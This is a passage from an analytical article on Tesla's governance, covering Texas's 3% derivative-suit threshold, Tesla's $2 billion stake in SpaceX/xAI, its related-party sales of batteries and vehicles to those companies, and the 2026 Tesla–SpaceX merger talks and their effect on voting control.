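Texas changed those rules in May 2025 with Senate Bill 29, which lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, that shareholders must own to bring a derivative suit. Tesla's board adopted the full 3% within days and did not need a shareholder vote.

Stephen Hawk needed about $2,000 of Tesla stock to put the xAI investment on the ballot. A 3% stake in Tesla would be about 112.6 million shares, based on the 3,752,431,984 outstanding on 23 January 2026, a week after Tesla signed the xAI agreement. Those shares would cost $37.6 billion at $334.09 each, the reference price in Musk's 2025 pay award.

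Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach 3%, but they would probably need a very large fund manager to join them. Tesla listed only two outside investors with more than 5% at the end of 2025, Vanguard with 6.1% and BlackRock with 5.0%. Such firms seldom lead lawsuits against companies they invest in. The pension funds that often lead these lawsuits usually own far less.

A group that reached the threshold would still have to overcome the business judgment rule, which Senate Bill 29 also wrote into statute. Under the rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interest. To rebut that presumption, shareholders must set out specific facts showing fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Showing that the Audit Committee was careless or paid too much would not be enough.

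Supporters of such limits argue that they stop lawyers from using shareholders with tiny holdings to extract settlements and fees. An earlier Delaware case over Tesla directors' pay offers some support for this argument. The plaintiff's lawyers won a fee of $176 million, which the Delaware Supreme Court cut to $71 million in January 2026.

A single shareholder filed that case in 2020, and the settlement brought Tesla $277 million from certain directors, who admitted no wrongdoing, according to Tesla's first-quarter report (2026). Under the 3% rule, a shareholder with an ordinary holding could not bring the case today.

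The first-quarter report described the dismissal of the Delaware suits but named no lawsuit over the $2 billion purchase, and none seems to have been filed since. The 3% rule is one likely reason. Another is that the stake has risen in value, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that Tesla had lost money.

Shareholders can still sue on their own behalf under federal securities law, where the 3% rule doesn't apply. They would need to show that Tesla misled them about the deal and that they lost money as a result. They can also vote against the directors, but only about a third of Tesla's board comes up for election each year. Denholm was the only one of the four Audit Committee members whose term ended in 2026.

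## How the investment ties Musk's companies together

Tesla's SpaceX shares are one of several links between Musk's companies. Musk owns a large part of both Tesla and SpaceX, Tesla sells batteries and vehicles to SpaceX and xAI, and the companies are working together on AI software and a chip factory. The sales and joint projects could matter more to Tesla's shareholders than the shares.

### Who owns what

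Musk controls SpaceX far more firmly than he controls Tesla. SpaceX's Class A shares, the kind Tesla owns, carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX calculated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the IPO, nearly all through Class B shares. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board. Nasdaq exempts companies controlled this way from some governance rules, and SpaceX said it intended to use the exemptions.

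Musk's share of SpaceX's value is much smaller than his share of its votes. Applying the prospectus percentages to the October share counts gives him about 5.8 billion of the 13.6 billion shares, or roughly 43%. He has only about 20% of the votes at Tesla, according to Webull's *As Musk Teases Tesla-SpaceX Merger, Here's What Shareholders Should Expect* (2026).

| Owner | Company owned | Share of the stock | Share of the votes |
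|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | SpaceX | about 43% (estimate) | about 82% |
| Musk | Tesla | 20.3%, including options | about 20% |
| Tesla | SpaceX | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| SpaceX | xAI | 100% | 100% |

SpaceX also reportedly invested $2 billion in xAI in 2025, but that is no longer a separate stake because SpaceX now owns all of xAI. Tesla paid for its shares after SpaceX and xAI merged, so the money went to SpaceX, which could spend it on rockets or AI.

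### What Tesla sells to SpaceX and xAI

Tesla sells far more to xAI and SpaceX than it buys from them. In 2025 it had revenue of $430.1 million from xAI, mainly for Megapacks, its container-sized batteries, and $143.3 million from SpaceX, mainly for vehicles. Under its agreements with the two companies, Tesla spent $4.0 million with xAI and $11.4 million with SpaceX. It also bought $3.3 million of advertising on X.

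xAI uses the Megapacks at its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, where they steady the power supply when demand peaks. Sales have grown since SpaceX took over xAI:

| Period | Tesla's Megapack revenue from SpaceX, including xAI |
|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $87 million |
| April to June 2026 | $318 million |
| July to September 2026 | $221 million |
| Nine months in total | $626 million |

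The second-quarter figure comes from EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports $405 Million in SpaceX Megapack Revenue in First Half* (2026), and the third-quarter figure is the nine-month total minus the first-half total.

SpaceX also owed Tesla $729 million at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports $729 Million in SpaceX Receivables as Directors Review Ties* (2026). Of that, $588 million was for Megapacks that Tesla had not yet delivered. Tesla would normally record revenue from those batteries only on delivery, so it will probably report more sales to SpaceX later.

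SpaceX reported in its S-1 that its purchases from Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $144 million in 2025, and that xAI's purchases from Tesla totaled $506 million in 2025, according to Electrek (2026). The SpaceX figure matches Tesla's, but the xAI figure is about $76 million higher than the revenue Tesla reported. Tesla did not explain the difference in its filing.

SpaceX's vehicle purchases included $131 million of Cybertrucks, Tesla's electric pickup, at full list price, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). Without those purchases, Cybertruck registrations would probably have fallen from the year before. Tesla earned revenue from the trucks, but an investor who took the registrations as a sign of public demand would have been misled.

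### The charge of circular finance

In circular finance, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier then reports higher sales that it has partly funded. Tesla's investment broadly fits this description, since SpaceX and xAI were already buying Tesla's batteries and vehicles.

The charge that Tesla invested in xAI to raise battery sales is weak, given the amounts involved. Tesla's energy business had revenue of $12.8 billion in 2025, according to Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), and xAI accounted for about 3.4% of it. Tesla's investment was more than four times what xAI spent with it that year.

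The Megapack purchases also started before the investment. SpaceX reported in its S-1 that it had bought $697 million of Megapacks over 2024 and 2025, including xAI's purchases. It could afford more without Tesla's money, since it held $24.7 billion in cash at the end of 2025, counting xAI's, and $51.3 billion on 30 September 2026.

Profit margins also don't support the charge that Musk is using SpaceX to make Tesla's results look better. If he were, Tesla's margin on its sales to SpaceX should have been unusually high. In the first quarter of 2026, Tesla sold SpaceX $87 million of Megapacks, which cost it $65 million, for a gross margin of about 25%. Tesla's energy business as a whole had a margin of 39.5% that quarter, based on its reported revenue and costs.

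A low margin raises the opposite worry, that Tesla sold its batteries to SpaceX too cheaply. But one quarter isn't enough to tell, because Tesla's average energy margin varies a lot. It fell to 20.4% in the following quarter, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Tesla's July earnings call.

Tesla has said that it sold vehicles to SpaceX at rates generally available to outsiders. It has not said this specifically about xAI's Megapacks, but it has said that its terms with companies affiliated with its directors are no less favorable than an outsider's.

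The best evidence for the charge that Tesla bought its stake to gain battery sales is the growth in those sales since it invested. Megapack revenue from nine months of 2026 was 46% higher than xAI's total for 2025. Once Tesla delivers the $588 million of outstanding batteries, the total since January will reach about $1.2 billion, or three-fifths of its investment. But large new data centers would need many batteries whoever owned the shares, and Tesla still has a stake it can sell. The sales justify reporting SpaceX's purchases separately from other customers', as Tesla does, but they don't show that Tesla invested to get them.

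### Grok in Tesla's cars

Grok works as a voice assistant in Tesla's cars. xAI, which makes Grok, has been a SpaceX subsidiary since February, so Tesla now gets the assistant from a company in which it holds a small stake.

Tesla seems to pay very little for Grok. Under its agreements with xAI, it spent $4.0 million in 2025 and $0.2 million in the first two months of 2026. The 2025 figure includes consulting and support as well as anything Tesla paid for Grok. These figures support Denholm's comparison of Grok with Spotify and make it harder to argue that Tesla needed a $2 billion stake to keep the assistant in its cars.

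Musk said in July that Tesla was also integrating mobile and internet services from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, into all its vehicles, according to Fortune (2026).

### Macrohard and Terafab

Macrohard, which Musk also calls Digital Optimus, is a project to build software that can do the work of a human office worker. It runs on xAI's Grok, and Tesla contributes its own AI work, but the project is much closer to xAI's business than to Tesla's.

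Terafab is a plan to manufacture chips, which Tesla and SpaceX both need in large numbers. Tesla uses them in cars and robots, and SpaceX uses them in data centers on the ground and, if its plans work out, in orbit. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* describes Terafab as a multibillion-dollar joint project. The article also reports that Tesla is building a solar factory and aims to supply panels for SpaceX's orbital data centers, which would add another large line of trade between the companies.

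When SpaceX filed its S-1 in May 2026, it described both Macrohard and Terafab as in "very early stages". The companies had not settled the financial terms or the intellectual property rights, and neither had made a binding commitment. Electrek called this a "sobering reality check" after months of promotion by Musk. A company preparing an IPO has good legal reasons to be cautious about unfinished plans, but without these terms, investors couldn't tell who would pay for a chip factory or who would own the software.

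Both companies disclosed early project work on Macrohard and Terafab in their second-quarter reports. Tesla told investors in July that it would spend more than $25 billion on capital projects in 2026, a sum that covers a chip factory as well as robotaxis, robots and solar production. In October SpaceX said it expected Terafab to produce chips in volume in 2028, according to the financial newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Neither company seems to have published how they will divide costs or ownership.

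The split of Macrohard's profits matters far more to Tesla than its SpaceX stake, which is too small to make up for a bad contract. If SpaceX earned $1 billion from Macrohard, Tesla's 0.14% stake would represent about $1.4 million, while an agreement that gave Tesla half the profits would be worth $500 million.

Musk has the opposite interest, because he owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla. If he holds an estimated 43% of SpaceX, he would gain a net $22 million or so for every $100 million of Terafab's costs that Tesla paid instead of SpaceX.

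### The merger talks

A full merger would remove the need to divide the projects. In January 2026, two days after Tesla disclosed its xAI investment, Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026) reported that SpaceX had discussed the possibility of merging with Tesla and that some investors were pushing for it. SpaceX bought xAI the following week. The idea of buying Tesla then drew little attention until July, when an analyst asked Musk about it on Tesla's earnings call. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk hints at Tesla (TSLA)-SpaceX merger on earnings call* (2026), Musk spoke of "more and more overlap" between the companies but said they would have to follow the appropriate process.

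On 20 October Musk revealed that the boards of Tesla and SpaceX had formed special committees to review a merger. He called the merger "a good idea" and said shareholders had asked for the review, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Because he runs both companies, he had to stay out of the discussions, which he compared to "an odd kabuki dance". *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger* (Gerut, 2026) puts the companies' combined value at $3.5 trillion.

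SpaceX asked its committee to evaluate a potential combination with Tesla. Tesla asked its own committee to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla's wording covered a merger but also smaller deals, such as a contract for Terafab.

On 29 September, Tesla signed credit agreements that let it borrow up to $30 billion. They also allow it to merge with a company Musk controls, provided it keeps investment-grade ratings from two of the three big rating agencies from the announcement until at least 90 days afterwards. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the documents in *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* and found that Tesla's previous main credit line did not permit such a merger. The change shows that Tesla and its lenders took the possibility seriously, though Tesla may have wanted the freedom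 to merge without having decided to do so.

By early November the companies had announced no terms or structure for a deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). The decision was still with the committees on 30 November, Scott (2026) reported in *Independent Committees Hold The Key As Musk Eyes Historic Tesla (NASDAQ*. The talks ended without agreement on 7 December, according to the Form 8-K Tesla filed about them.

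Tesla's stake would have made almost no difference to a merger. Musk can decide a SpaceX shareholder vote alone, so Tesla's 0.03% of the votes could not affect the result. The shares were worth about $2.4 billion in late November, roughly 0.15% of Tesla's $1.6 trillion market value in July, so they would hardly have changed the merger price either.

Musk argued that the companies should merge because their work on robotics and chip design increasingly overlaps. A single company could build Terafab without arguing over who pays, and could move engineers and chips to wherever they were most useful. A merger would also end the conflict of interest in sales between Tesla and SpaceX, because the same shareholders would own both sides. But that benefit depends on a fair merger price, and setting the price would involve the same conflict on a much larger scale.

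The main objection concerns control. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, argued that a merger would dilute everyone's holdings except Musk's. Dilution alone isn't a loss, since a smaller share of a bigger company can be worth just as much. Votes are different. Suppose that SpaceX bought Tesla with new Class A shares at the July valuations that Webull cites, $1.75 trillion for SpaceX and $1.6 trillion for Tesla. With SpaceX's October share counts, the result would be approximately:

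| | In Tesla today | In the combined company |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's share of the stock | 20% | 32% |
| Musk's share of the votes | 20% | 72% |
| Tesla's other shareholders' share of the stock | 80% | 38% |
| Tesla's other shareholders' share of the votes | 80% | 13% |

Musk would own a larger share of the combined company's stock than he does of Tesla's, but less than the 43% he has of SpaceX, so Dow's point holds only for his Tesla stake. Tesla's other shareholders would lose much more voting power than ownership, and could no longer outvote Musk.

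Lambert found in Tesla's 2026 proxy statement that Musk's stock awards would pay out quickly if Tesla merged with SpaceX. Musk could therefore gain from a merger that did little for other shareholders, which is a good reason to keep him out of the negotiations.

Without a merger, Tesla and SpaceX still have to agree on who pays for Terafab and who owns Macrohard. Those agreements would be related person transactions, so they would go to Tesla's Audit Committee, which was also responsible for reviewing the $2 billion investment.
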